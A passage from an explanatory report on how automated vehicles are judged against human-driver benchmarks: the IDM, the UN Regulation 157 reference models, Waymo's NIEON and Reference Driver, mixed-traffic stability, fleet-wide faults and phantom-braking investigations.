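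Measured compliance depends heavily on the formula, as a variant called IDM+ shows. IDM+ calculates one acceleration for the open road and one for following, and uses the smaller. Its equilibrium gap is exactly s*, so a driver whose gap varies evenly around equilibrium is below the standard half the time. With the same recordings, median compliance under IDM+ was 50% in the simulator and 38% on the motorway. Adjenughwure and colleagues suggest using IDM+ to simulate less safe drivers, but the change in compliance here came from the formula, since the recorded driving was the same.

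The standard also depends on how hard the driver is assumed to brake. For example, a follower might be travelling at 25 metres per second and closing in at 3 metres per second, with T at 1.2 seconds, s₀ at 2 metres and a at 1 metre per second squared. Raising the comfortable deceleration b from 1.5 to 6 metres per second squared then reduces s* from about 63 metres to 47 metres. A driver with a gap of 50 metres would therefore fail if b is 1.5 but pass if it is 6.

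When Adjenughwure and colleagues changed the calibration to favour parameters that agreed with the safe gap, median compliance with the IDM rose to about 90%, and the typical fitted value of the braking parameter b went to 6 metres per second squared, the highest they allowed. They conclude that drivers overestimate their braking or accept some risk, though they also say the IDM may be too cautious compared with people. Ordinary recordings hardly determine b, so an assessor could move this pass mark by many metres without contradicting the data.

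### Average, attentive, and competent and careful drivers

The meaning of "as safe as a human" depends on which human is the reference. An average over all drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Suppose attentive drivers crash in 10 of every 1,000 conflicts, and impaired or distracted drivers, who make up a tenth of all drivers, crash in 300. The average is then 39. A system that crashed in 20 would crash about half as often as the average driver but twice as often as an attentive one.

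UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, requires a system to minimise risk at least as well as a "competent and careful" driver could. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January 2026 draft of the newer global rules set the same standard and also required an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable safety risk.

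Besides attention, a competent and careful driver needs skill in an emergency and care before one arises. Olleja separates crash avoidance, which is braking or steering when a collision is imminent, from conflict avoidance, which is acting earlier to keep the situation from becoming dangerous. A reference driver that takes over only once a conflict has begun can represent competence but can hardly represent care, because a careful driver might have left a longer gap and never entered the conflict.

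### The two models in Regulation 157

Annex 3 of the regulation turns the phrase into two computer models. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) describe and test both in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*. The models can brake but not steer, and they cover three situations: a car cuts in from the next lane, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes.

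The first model works with fixed thresholds and delays. In a cut-in, it proceeds as follows:

1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 metres of the centre of its own lane.
2. Once the car leaves this zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds before it can brake.
3. It then brakes only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
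4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 metres per second squared, which is close to a full emergency stop.

The regulation gives no source for these values. Olleja and colleagues trace some of the reasoning to JAMA, the Japanese car makers' association.

The second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, adjusts its braking to the level of danger. It predicts whether the two cars' paths will meet and calculates two danger scores between 0 and 1. The first rises when the situation calls for defensive driving, and the model brakes in proportion to it, reaching 4 m/s² at a score of 1. The second rises above zero when a crash is imminent, and braking can then reach 6 m/s².

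During approval, assessors use the models to help decide which crashes count as preventable. They simulate the same situation with the reference driver and with the automated system. The system has to avoid any crash that the reference driver avoids. If the reference driver crashes, assessors can treat the crash as unpreventable. Under the regulation, "guidance can be taken" from the models, so their results are not binding.

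They also leave out some of the most important conflicts in mixed traffic. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Safety assessment for autonomous vehicles*, point out that neither model works for motorway merging, the manoeuvre behind the breakdowns in Kerner's simulations. They used reinforcement learning with added safety constraints to train a replacement, and report that it handled difficult merges more safely than human drivers. It may be a useful target, but because it outperforms people, showing that it represents what a person could do would require other evidence.

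### Current and forthcoming rules

The 01 series of Regulation 157 took effect on 4 January 2023, according to UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157*. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) describes a later supplement on lane changes and on the system's status after the engine starts. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that a UN working party supported a British and German proposal on safety management in September 2026. Neither change concerns the driver models.

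The global rules that a UN forum approved in June 2026 are not yet in force as a UN regulation. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft, numbered 185. The draft will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

The new rules depend less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the system is safe, and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the United Kingdom proposed wording in May 2026 for the guidance on the competent and careful standard. The proposed wording allows for approaches based on a reference driver and others based on behaviour. The European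 Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), last consolidated in March 2026, sets out the EU's own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles.

With this flexibility, a manufacturer could supply its own reference driver model. UN News reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, so the assessor would also have to judge the quality of that model.

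### Thirty-eight near-crashes

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman knew of only one earlier published assessment of the Regulation 157 models, which used everyday driving from the highD recordings. They instead used data from SHRP2, an American project that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers over two years. They narrowed 685 cut-in events, all but three of them near-crashes, to 38 in which an undistracted driver had avoided a collision by braking.

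For each event, they reconstructed the paths of both cars and removed the driver's reaction, so that the driver's car continued at constant speed. They then let one of the models control that car from the moment the model began to brake. The other car always followed its recorded path. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
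| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Timing compared with the human | – | later in 27 of 34 | earlier in 28 of 38 |
| Median difference | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The first model's three crashes all involved a car moving sideways quickly, which the model's fixed delay of 1.15 seconds explains. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide and both cars are 1.8 metres wide. When the other car leaves the 0.375-metre zone, its side is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking. If it moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second, it is only 0.1 metres over the marking when the delay ends. At 1.5 metres per second, it is 1.25 metres over and directly in the model's path. A person would see the faster movement as more urgent and respond sooner.

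The second model has nearly the opposite fault. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and once it reacted to a car two lanes away. The earlier highD study also found that the model often responded to cars that never left their lane.

The evidence against the first model is stronger. Olleja and colleagues think their drivers were probably no better than average. Two thirds were under 35, and SHRP2 found near-crashes mainly by looking for hard braking or swerving, so it would often have missed drivers who anticipated the cut-in and slowed gently. A competent and careful driver should therefore brake earlier than these drivers did, yet the first model braked later. The same reasoning partly justifies the second model's early braking. That braking can also be mild, which the comparison missed because it measured only when braking began.

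The crash counts need more caution. The human drivers had no crashes because of how the researchers selected the events. Three crashes in the 24 events that needed a reaction is a rate of 12.5%, but with so few events, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 32%.

A reference driver that reacts late lets unsafe systems pass. Suppose the automated vehicle is travelling at 30 metres per second when a car doing 20 cuts in. The first model loses 11.5 metres of gap during its delay and about 9.5 more while braking to match the other car's speed, so it avoids a crash only if the gap was at least 21 metres when the other car left its zone. A person who braked equally hard but half a second sooner would need only 16. A system that crashes at gaps between 16 and 21 metres therefore does no worse than the benchmark, even though that person would have avoided the crash.

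A reference driver that reacts too early causes the opposite error. Suppose a car in the next lane drifts slightly, then swerves in two seconds later. A model that brakes at 2 metres per second squared from the first drift will by then be 4 metres further back and 4 metres per second slower than a driver who did not brake. It may avoid a crash that a careful person who had sensibly ignored the drift could not. The assessor would then require the system to prevent a crash that no human would have prevented. A regulator might want such a strict rule, but could not justify it by what human drivers can do. If manufacturers met the rule by making their vehicles brake at every drift, those vehicles would also disturb the traffic behind them more often.

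Olleja and colleagues recommend adding a measure of urgency to both models, such as the other car's sideways speed. In a thesis, Olleja proposes a definition of when a lane change starts that includes a threshold for this speed, and warns against basing the safety targets of driver-assistance systems only on observed behaviour. Drivers looked away from the road less often and more briefly as the time to collision shortened, but they adapted only modestly to the crash risk of a short time gap.

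### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has developed a reference driver called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. The modelled driver has an initial expectation, for instance that a car waiting at a junction will stay there. The driver starts to respond when events contradict that expectation, and responds sooner when the conflict escalates faster.

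In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used NIEON to judge Waymo's driving system. They reconstructed fatal crashes from a ten-year period in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates, and simulated them with either NIEON or the Waymo system in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In the 16 simulated conflicts, NIEON prevented 10 collisions, reduced the severity of 5 and made no difference to 1. The Waymo system prevented 12 and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, compared with 84% for NIEON.

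An attentive driver would have prevented 10 of these crashes, which suggests that the original drivers set a low standard. Scanlon and colleagues stress that no real person is as consistently attentive as NIEON, so the Waymo system did better than a demanding benchmark. But its lead of two prevented crashes out of 16 is too small to show how it would compare with NIEON in other conflicts. The summary of results also doesn't include the software's version or date, which matters because Waymo keeps changing the system.

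In the near-crash study, the original drivers avoided a crash in all 38 SHRP2 events, whereas every conflict in Chandler ended in a death. We therefore can't estimate how often people crash in such conflicts from either sample, and a reference driver tuned on only one of them could be badly wrong about the other.

### The Reference Driver

NIEON predicts when a driver responds. Its successor, which Waymo calls the Reference Driver, also predicts whether the driver brakes or steers and how the manoeuvre develops. Schumann and colleagues published the model in *Nature Communications* in June 2026. The model uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so that what they observe matches what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to make progress, stay in lane and avoid collisions.

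The simulated driver repeats these steps:

1. It estimates the other car's position and speed from the car's apparent size and how fast that size is growing. Growth below a threshold is invisible to it. At twice the distance, the closing speed has to be about four times as high before the driver notices.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other car, giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules. If the car starts breaking a rule, the driver gives less weight to the expectation that it will comply.
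3. It adds up surprise, which accumulates faster the worse its current plan looks.
4. When the total reaches a threshold, it considers a limited number of new plans and chooses the best one it finds. The comparison takes account of collision risk, impact speed, lost speed, leaving the lane and harsh braking or steering.
5. It carries out the plan, with a 0.2-second delay if the foot has to move between pedals.

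In one simulation, both cars were going 15 metres per second with a time gap of 1.5 seconds when the leader braked hard. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to change pedals, for a total of 1.4 seconds. At 25 metres per second and a time gap of 1 second, perception took about 0.2 seconds. The first Regulation 157 model would use the same 1.15 seconds in every cut-in.

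Schumann and colleagues compared the model with people in three kinds of conflict:

| Conflict | Human data | Used to set the parameters? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes hard | Trend lines from earlier studies of response time and braking | Yes | Similar trends in both |
| Oncoming car enters the lane | 21 or 22 drivers per variant, simulator in Leeds | Yes | Similar choices and collision patterns; steering times less accurate |
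| Car turns into the lane at a junction | 26 drivers per variant, simulator in Guelph, Canada | No | Similar collision patterns; median response times mostly within 0.2 s |

The junction test is the most convincing, because the researchers had fixed the parameters before using those data. The evidence for car following is weaker. The model matches general trends, but the researchers tuned it by hand on the same data. The model collided with a braking leader only at a time gap of 0.5 seconds, but the human studies do not cover gaps that short. The published tests also assume that the other vehicle does not react to the driver, and they come only from English-speaking countries, apart from some African data on how hard drivers brake.

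Waymo describes the model as a competent and careful driver, but Schumann and colleagues set out to reproduce what human drivers do, including their failures. In one variant of the oncoming-car test, the other car headed straight for the driver at a shallow angle. Most of the human participants collided with it, and so did the model in 82.3% of its runs. A system that also collided would match the benchmark. That may be fair if nobody could reasonably have avoided the collision, but the participants' collisions alone don't establish that nobody could.

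Better planning would probably have prevented some of those collisions. When Schumann and colleagues let the model consider ten times as many plans, its collision rate in that variant fell from 82.3% to 51.6%. When they removed the gradual build-up of surprise, it avoided every collision with the car that turned at the junction without stopping, a situation in which people often crashed. These limits make the simulated driver more human but also an easier benchmark to beat.

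### Who sets the benchmark

Four of the paper's seven authors, including the corresponding author, work for Waymo, which says it uses the Reference Driver to assess how well its system avoids crashes. The company being judged therefore helped choose how many plans the benchmark driver considers and how quickly surprise builds up. The first Regulation 157 model raises a milder version of the same concern because the background to its values comes from a car makers' association.

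This does not show that anyone chose the settings to favour Waymo. The other three authors are at Delft University of Technology, the junction data came from a separate Canadian study, and the model did about as badly there as people did. Waymo has also released the research code under a licence that allows non-commercial use, including research benchmarking. Its announcement does not compare its own system with the new model, so there are no such results to dispute yet.

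A team with no stake in the result could check some of the important choices by running the model on the 38 SHRP2 near-crashes, where human braking times are known, and on reconstructed crashes that people failed to avoid. A regulator could then finalize the settings before any manufacturer submits results. The regulator would also have to decide how much better a competent and careful driver should be than the simulator participants. That decision depends on how much risk is acceptable, which can't be determined by fitting a model to human data.

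## Where the human baseline does not fit machine drivers

Reference drivers can be used to compare what happens in a conflict, whereas a baseline taken from ordinary following is usually used to compare gaps and accelerations. The sixth premise is that a given gap or acceleration means the same for a machine as for a person. This already looked doubtful for gaps because reaction times differ. Glances away from the road, sensor range and braking limits also matter.

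### What a gap has to cover

A person following 1.2 seconds behind another car needs part of that time to notice that it is braking and move a foot to the pedal. The rest has to cover glances at a mirror, a road sign or a phone. People can make up for slow reactions by looking further ahead. If the car two ahead brakes, and both drivers behind it see its brake lights and react in one second, they brake at the same moment and the gap between them does not shrink. It is unclear how much drivers rely on this. According to Zhou and colleagues, traditional theory assumes that drivers mostly watch the car directly ahead, while Kesting and Treiber inferred from fitting models to Stuttgart data that drivers anticipate.

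An automated vehicle's sensors monitor the road continuously, but they have a limited range and can miss a vehicle or detect one that is not there. The automated vehicle also takes time to respond, and the ACC cars at AstaZero took longer than a typical driver. Its software may also limit how hard it brakes.

Suppose four followers each drive at 20 metres per second, 24 metres (1.2 seconds) behind a leader. The leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops in 25 metres, so each follower has 49 metres to stop. The delays and braking strengths below are illustrative assumptions.

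| Follower | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance needed to stop (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive person | 1.0 | 8 | 45 | Stops with 4 m to spare |
| Person looking away | 2.0 | 8 | 65 | Hits the leader at 16 m/s |
| Quick machine | 0.3 | 8 | 31 | Stops with 18 m to spare |
| Quick machine, limited braking | 0.3 | 3 | 73 | Hits the leader at 12 m/s |

An assessor who compared only gaps would give all four the same mark. The quick machine with full braking could follow at 10 metres, or half a second, which is tailgating by human standards, and still have the same 4-metre margin as the attentive person.

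Letting the machine follow so closely would be risky, though. If it once took a full second to detect the braking, it would hit the leader at a closing speed of 8 metres per second, whereas with a 24-metre gap it would still stop in time. The gap a machine needs therefore depends on its occasional slow detections as well as its usual delay, and a recording of uneventful following may not include any slow detections.

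The following gap doesn't reflect a machine's sensor range, because the leader is normally well within it. Suppose a machine can detect a stationary car from up to 100 metres away, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 metres per second squared. It can stop in time only if it is driving below about 24 metres per second, or 85 km/h. At 30 metres per second it could keep the same gap as a human driver, but if the leader changed lanes and revealed a stopped car, it could not stop in time.

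### One formula fitted to people and machines

*Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, November 2026) fitted the IDM separately to the four possible pairings of a human-driven or automated follower with a human-driven or automated leader.

The recordings came from three collections. Ultra-AV combines several open datasets, including Waymo's, HIGH-SIM covers a Florida motorway, and Lyft Level 5 covers urban and suburban roads. The researchers cut the recordings into about 10.7 million overlapping four-second segments. A neural network inferred the IDM parameters from the first two seconds of each segment, and the researchers then used those parameters to simulate the next two. At the end of the segment, the typical gap error was 0.61 metres.

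A second network learned which parameters go with which pairing, speed and time gap, so that it could supply parameters for simulated traffic. With these the typical error was 1.25 metres. The average fitted parameters in the test data were:

| Follower and leader | Standstill gap s₀ (m) | Time gap T (s) | Maximum acceleration a (m/s²) | Comfortable deceleration b (m/s²) | Desired speed v₀ (m/s) |
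|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV behind AV | 4.9 | 1.43 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 29.1 |
| AV behind human | 2.4 | 1.99 | 0.58 | 1.61 | 23.7 |
| Human behind human | 2.4 | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.65 | 22.0 |
| Human behind AV | 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.43 | 2.76 | 13.6 |

These averages combine all speeds, but whether AVs kept longer or shorter time gaps than human followers depended on speed. AV followers kept longer gaps at 10 metres per second and shorter ones at 20 and 30. Replacing people with AVs therefore reduced the calculated flow at the low speed and raised it at the other two. In simulations on a ring road, all-AV traffic had the lowest flow of any mix once the road was congested, which is when extra capacity would be most useful.

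The same vehicles were less stable in slow traffic, where an assessor using a human gap curve would call them cautious, than in fast traffic, where the assessor would call them aggressive. At 10 metres per second, where the AVs left the longest time gaps, 57–67% of sampled followers in each pairing amplified some oscillation, and human followers did so too. The share fell to 27–53% at 20 metres per second and 14–24% at 30, and at both speeds it was higher for AV followers than for human ones.

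The fitted parameters suggest why a longer gap did not make the AVs stable. At 10 metres per second, the average parameters give a stability sum of 0.70 for an AV behind a human and 0.80 for a human behind a human, even though the AV's T is 0.64 seconds longer. With the human followers' maximum acceleration, the AV's sum would be 0.86, so its lower maximum acceleration cancels the benefit of the longer gap. This is only an illustration, since the averages do not describe any particular vehicle.

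### How rows of AVs build up a wave

Most followers in the study amplified oscillations only slightly. Even at 10 metres per second, nine in ten had a peak gain below about 1.07. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli then simulated 100 random lines of 100 vehicles for each mix and multiplied the responses of all the followers in a line to get the total amplification. In the worst mixes, the 95th percentile of total amplification was nearly 3.5 at 10 metres per second and about 1.4 at 20. At 30 it stayed below 1.05 in every mix.

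For an oscillation to grow by a factor of 3.5 across 99 followers, it needs to grow by an average of only 1.3% at each one. The growth accumulates because AVs tend to amplify the same slow oscillations. A follower that damped those oscillations would undo some of the growth.

The worst mixes had a high share of AVs, grouped together. The study measures grouping by a clustering value, which is zero when the order is random. If half the vehicles are automated, the average row of AVs is two long in random order and five long at a clustering value of 0.6.

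The order of the vehicles matters less than this suggests. In a calculation for small disturbances, the swing that reaches the last car is a product, so reordering the factors does not change it. Grouping AVs can still increase the swing by creating more pairs in which one AV follows another. It also makes the number of AVs vary more from line to line. With 80% AVs, a clustering value of 0.6 roughly doubles the standard deviation of the number of AVs in a line of 100, from 4 to 8, and the 95th percentile will tend to come from lines with unusually many AVs.

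The order of the cars does affect how large the swing gets in the middle of the line. Suppose 50 AVs each enlarge a swing by 1.3% and 50 human drivers each reduce it by 1%. The last car's swing is then about 15% larger than the first car's, however they are arranged. But if the AVs all come first, the swing nearly doubles by the fiftieth car. If the two kinds alternate, it never grows by much more than 15%.

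### How far the comparison can be trusted

The finding about gaps is better supported than the finding about waves. Time gaps are visible in the recordings, and the gaps calculated from the fitted formula broadly agreed with them. The waves last much longer than anything the fits covered. Typical unstable oscillations last about 57 seconds or more at 10 metres per second, nearly ten minutes at 20, and about 26 minutes at 30.

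The researchers fitted the parameters to a few seconds of driving. Longer checks of 40 seconds, one example for each pairing, gave gap errors of 1.7 to 2.5 metres. That is encouraging, but 40 seconds is less than one full oscillation even at the lowest speed. Further simulations with a leader whose speed rose and fell agreed with the calculated pattern, but they used the same fitted formula, so they confirm the calculation and not the behaviour of real cars.

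The data mix differences between roads with differences between drivers. Human drivers following AVs have an average desired speed of 13.6 metres per second (about 49 km/h), compared with 105 km/h for AVs following AVs. This difference seems to come from comparing city streets with motorways rather than from the kind of driver. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli acknowledge that the AVs' shorter gaps at high speed may partly reflect the motorways where they were recorded. They also found that the comfortable deceleration of human drivers following human drivers had two peaks, one mainly from the motorway recordings and the other from Lyft's.

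The fast-traffic results for people driving behind AVs are based on little data. An IDM driver cannot follow steadily at more than their desired speed, and the average and spread of the fitted desired speeds imply that at most about 3% of these drivers' fits have a desired speed above 30 metres per second.

The label "automated" is broad, since Ultra-AV includes the OpenACC recordings of cars with driver assistance. The study also covers only a single lane, without merging.

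The IDM has no reaction delay, so a fit to an automated vehicle has to represent the vehicle's delay with other parameters, perhaps as a low maximum acceleration. Two vehicles with different delays could then receive similar parameters and still behave differently in an emergency. Using one formula for people and machines keeps the method consistent, but it hides some of the differences an assessor needs to know about.

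### The same error in many vehicles

Comparing one automated vehicle with one human driver leaves out whether many vehicles in a fleet will make the same error at once. When a driver misjudges a gap, the driver in the next car usually doesn't make the same mistake at the same time. Human errors are not completely independent, since fog, ice and low sun affect many drivers at once. But vehicles with identical software can all fail in the same way when they meet the same conditions.

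A per-vehicle comparison gives the same score to two fleets of 1,000 vehicles if the average vehicle in each brakes wrongly once in 1,000 days, even if the errors are spread differently over time. Suppose the errors in the first fleet are independent. About one vehicle a day then brakes wrongly, and ten or more do so on only about one day in nine million. In the second fleet, a shared fault makes all 1,000 vehicles brake wrongly on the same day, once in 1,000 days.

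That score understates the risk when errors make one another worse. It would be fair in the long run if each error did the same harm wherever and whenever it happened. Suppose a shadow under a bridge gives each AV a 1% chance of braking, and five AVs approach in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five brake is one in ten billion. If the shadow makes either all five brake or none, the chance is one in a hundred. When all five brake, the traffic behind has to absorb five slowdowns at once.

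Shared faults also make test results less informative. If 1,000 vehicles drive for three days without an error, and errors are independent, an assessor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about one per 1,000 vehicle-days. If the fault depends on a condition that affects the whole fleet on a given day, the assessor has only three independent observations and can be 95% confident only that the daily probability of the fault is below about 63%.

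Recalls show how widely one fault can spread. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because their software might let them enter a closed freeway construction zone (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two more recalls in November covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles, after some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). These totals count the vehicles that needed the repair, most of which may never have made the error.

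Zhou and colleagues make a related argument about traffic waves. They argue that identical machines can synchronise and amplify small errors that varied human responses would absorb. Their evidence is the simulated ACC platoon, which brakes unrealistically hard, so the recalls are better evidence that identical machines make the same errors, although they do not concern waves.

One update to shared software can correct a fault in every vehicle that runs it, which no training course could do for human drivers. An update can also introduce a new fault in all of them at once.

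### Unneeded braking

Automated systems sometimes brake hard when nothing requires it. People do too, but for different reasons. Recent US investigations give some idea of the consequences.

The largest investigation concerned Tesla. NHTSA (2026) opened it in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. It followed complaints that Model 3 and Model Y cars slowed suddenly while using cruise control or a more advanced assistance feature. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road and no vehicle ahead in their lane. Part of the pattern in Tesla's data matched the company's mid-2021 change from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

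The other two investigations concerned driverless-taxi developers, Cruise and Zoox. Both ended in recalls.

| System | Vehicles | Reports or events | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla driver assistance (closed June 2026) | 695,000 | 25,900 reports | None identified |
| Zoox automated vehicles (closed March 2025) | 258 | Total not published | 4, of which 3 caused injury |
| Cruise automated vehicles (closed August 2024) | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10, of which 4 caused injury |

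These figures do not allow a ranking. The Tesla figure is a count of reports, which rose with publicity, while the Cruise figure is a count of all hard braking above a threshold, appropriate or not, as NHTSA (2024) notes. None of the three closing reports gives the distance driven or a comparable rate for human drivers, so they do not show that the machines brake needlessly more often than people.

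A plausible explanation for the difference in crashes is that Tesla drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a stop, whereas a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to do this. If a following driver copies the braking after a delay, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. When a Tesla loses 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, and the driver behind needs one second to react, the gap shrinks by 6.7 metres, which is unpleasant but not dangerous if the gap was 30 metres. If a driverless taxi brakes from 10 metres per second to a standstill, a cyclist 8 metres behind who needs a second to react and brakes equally hard will hit it.

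NHTSA closed the Tesla case because the demonstrated hazard was low, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect exists. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in 2026 before the case closed. Tesla had issued two software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022.

Unneeded braking can be harmful in cars with a person at the wheel. In a separate investigation of Honda's automatic emergency braking, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to the alleged defect. In January 2025, it began an engineering analysis of about 295,000 other Hondas with the same alleged problem (NHTSA, 2025). Emergency braking is a different function from cruise control, so these reports are not evidence about how cars follow other vehicles.

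A car-following baseline would miss much of the danger of needless braking. When a car brakes for a shadow, the gap in front of it grows, so on a plot of gap against speed it looks more cautious than before. The danger is to the vehicle behind, which the acceleration law leaves out. A recall notice from NHTSA (2025) describes how a Zoox vehicle might brake hard when a motorcyclist approaches fast from behind or a cyclist enters a nearby crosswalk. Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA likewise describes vehicles or cyclists suddenly approaching from the rear. A law based on the gap ahead and the speed difference to the leader cannot represent the error, however well calibrated, because neither input contains information about these other road users.

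The two cases also show how much of a fleet can share a fault. Cruise estimated that all 1,194 of its vehicles had the defect. According to NHTSA (2025), Zoox had released corrected software to every affected vehicle by 7 November 2024, four months before it filed the recall.

### A baseline for outcomes

An assessor can still compare a machine with human drivers by checking whether its results are at least as good as theirs, rather than whether it responds as they would. An assessor using a behaviour baseline would penalise the quick machine for following at 10 metres, whereas one using an outcome baseline would measure how much room it had left after the leader stopped and how often it failed to stop in time.

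Braking is best judged by its effect on the driver behind. An assessor could record how often that driver has to brake hard and how small the gap becomes, then collect the same figures behind human-driven cars on the same roads. This would catch needless braking, such as braking for shadows, without anyone having to work out what the automated vehicle had detected. It would also avoid penalising necessary hard braking that left the following driver enough room.

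Wave growth can also be measured without a human formula. The assessor varies the leader's speed and measures whether the swing is larger at the end of a line of real vehicles than it would be behind human drivers. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli recommend including slow, regular speed changes, which short tests can miss. This is practical at 10 metres per second, where ten swings of 57 seconds take under ten minutes and less than six kilometres of road. At 30 metres per second, a single swing lasts 26 minutes and would be difficult to test.

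Gaps are still a useful measure of road space, which means the same for every vehicle, but they should not also be used to measure stability. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli argue that lengthening the AVs' gaps further would reduce capacity without necessarily stopping amplification, and that improving the response to the leader's speed could reduce amplification without lowering capacity. An assessor who only checked that gaps were human-like would miss that improvement, but could reward it by measuring both capacity and amplification.

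An outcome baseline for crashes still requires simulated conflicts and some model of how people react in them. The human figures must also come from the same speeds and roads as the machine's. The results apply only to the version of the vehicle tested. A test of Teslas with radar in early 2021 would have been poor evidence about the camera-only cars that followed a few months later, even if both had kept the same gaps.

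## How human driving changes around automated vehicles

Software updates change how AVs drive, but the sixth premise also requires human driving to stay the same as AVs spread. Human driving can appear to change for two reasons. Drivers may respond differently to the same gap, speed and speed difference because the leader is automated. An acceleration law fitted to older recordings would then be out of date. Or drivers may respond as before but meet different situations, such as a leader that holds its speed more steadily. The old law would then still hold, but a range of gaps taken from the old recordings would not. Most studies report only the time gap, which can change for either reason.

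### Drivers who believe the leader is automated

In *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022) changed only what drivers believed about the car ahead. On a straight road near Rozenburg in the Netherlands, 18 men drove their own cars behind a Toyota Prius. The same professional driver drove the Prius in every run, but in some runs it carried a fake laser sensor and a "Self-driving" sticker.

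Half of the participants kept a longer time gap behind the supposed AV and the other half kept a shorter one, with no significant difference overall. The experiment could easily have missed a small change, because each car's satellite position was only accurate to 4 metres. If the two cars' errors were independent, a measured gap could be wrong by about 5.7 metres, or 0.4 seconds at the speeds driven.

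The participants' behaviour did change in other manoeuvres. Before each run, they waited beside the road and signalled by hand the last moment at which they would pull out in front of the approaching Prius. They accepted shorter time gaps when the car looked automated, and the gaps shrank further after some participants had read that it detected everything around it. Nobody pulled out, so the gaps reflect what drivers thought they would do. In actual driving, they also left less room when they pulled back in after overtaking the supposed AV.

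In *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*, Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) put 47 drivers in a simulator, varied the AV's appearance and driving style separately, and fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each drive. The abstract reports shorter time gaps behind AVs, but the statistical tests do not support this. In the regression, an automated appearance changed the model's desired time gap by only 0.06 seconds, a difference that chance could easily explain.

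The change in standstill gap is more likely to be real. The gap was 1.3 metres smaller behind a car that looked automated, or 1.6 metres with the IDM+ formula. The same regressions include a term of nearly equal size and opposite sign for cars that both looked and drove like AVs. That term is too uncertain to rely on, but it means the gap might not shrink behind a real AV. In the stretch of road analysed, the lead cars differed only in appearance. Participants had seen the two driving styles earlier on the route, so the experiment tested their expectations more than their reactions.

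Trust may explain why averages move so little. In a Chinese field test with ten drivers, reviewed by Reddy and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found that drivers who trusted AVs followed a recognisable AV more closely, while sceptics left a larger gap. Neither group changed its behaviour when the AV was not recognisable. In a mixed group, these opposite responses could leave the average gap unchanged but increase its spread. However, Reddy and colleagues found a smaller spread in T when the leader looked automated and AVs had earlier driven in their own style.

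Drivers who distrust AVs may still drive aggressively around them. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang (2022) report a web-based experiment with 36 drivers. Aggressive and moderate drivers felt more anxious around AVs than around human-driven cars, and were more likely to choose aggressive actions.

### The same driver in different traffic

When drivers cannot tell that the leader is automated, any change in their driving must be a response to how it moves. In a US field test by Rahmati and colleagues, nine drivers followed a car that reproduced either a human speed profile or an AV's. A later analysis of the data found that drivers' speed was 18.8% less volatile, and their acceleration 23.5% less volatile, behind the AV profile than behind the human one. Both reductions could occur even if drivers applied the same acceleration law in each case, because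 a steadier leader gives them less to react to.

Simulator studies have also surrounded drivers with unmarked AVs. Aramrattana, Fu and Selpi used a three-lane motorway in *Behavioral Adaptation of Drivers When Driving among Automated Vehicles* (2022), and de Zwart, Kamphuis and Cleij used AVs that followed more closely than people do. On public roads, Wen, Cui and Jian compared people driving behind Waymo's cars with people driving behind human-driven ones. The table takes its figures for these three studies from Reddy and colleagues.

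| Study | Could drivers recognise the AVs? | How the AVs drove | Time gap in human traffic → with AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soni and colleagues, test road | Yes | Like the human-driven car | No significant change |
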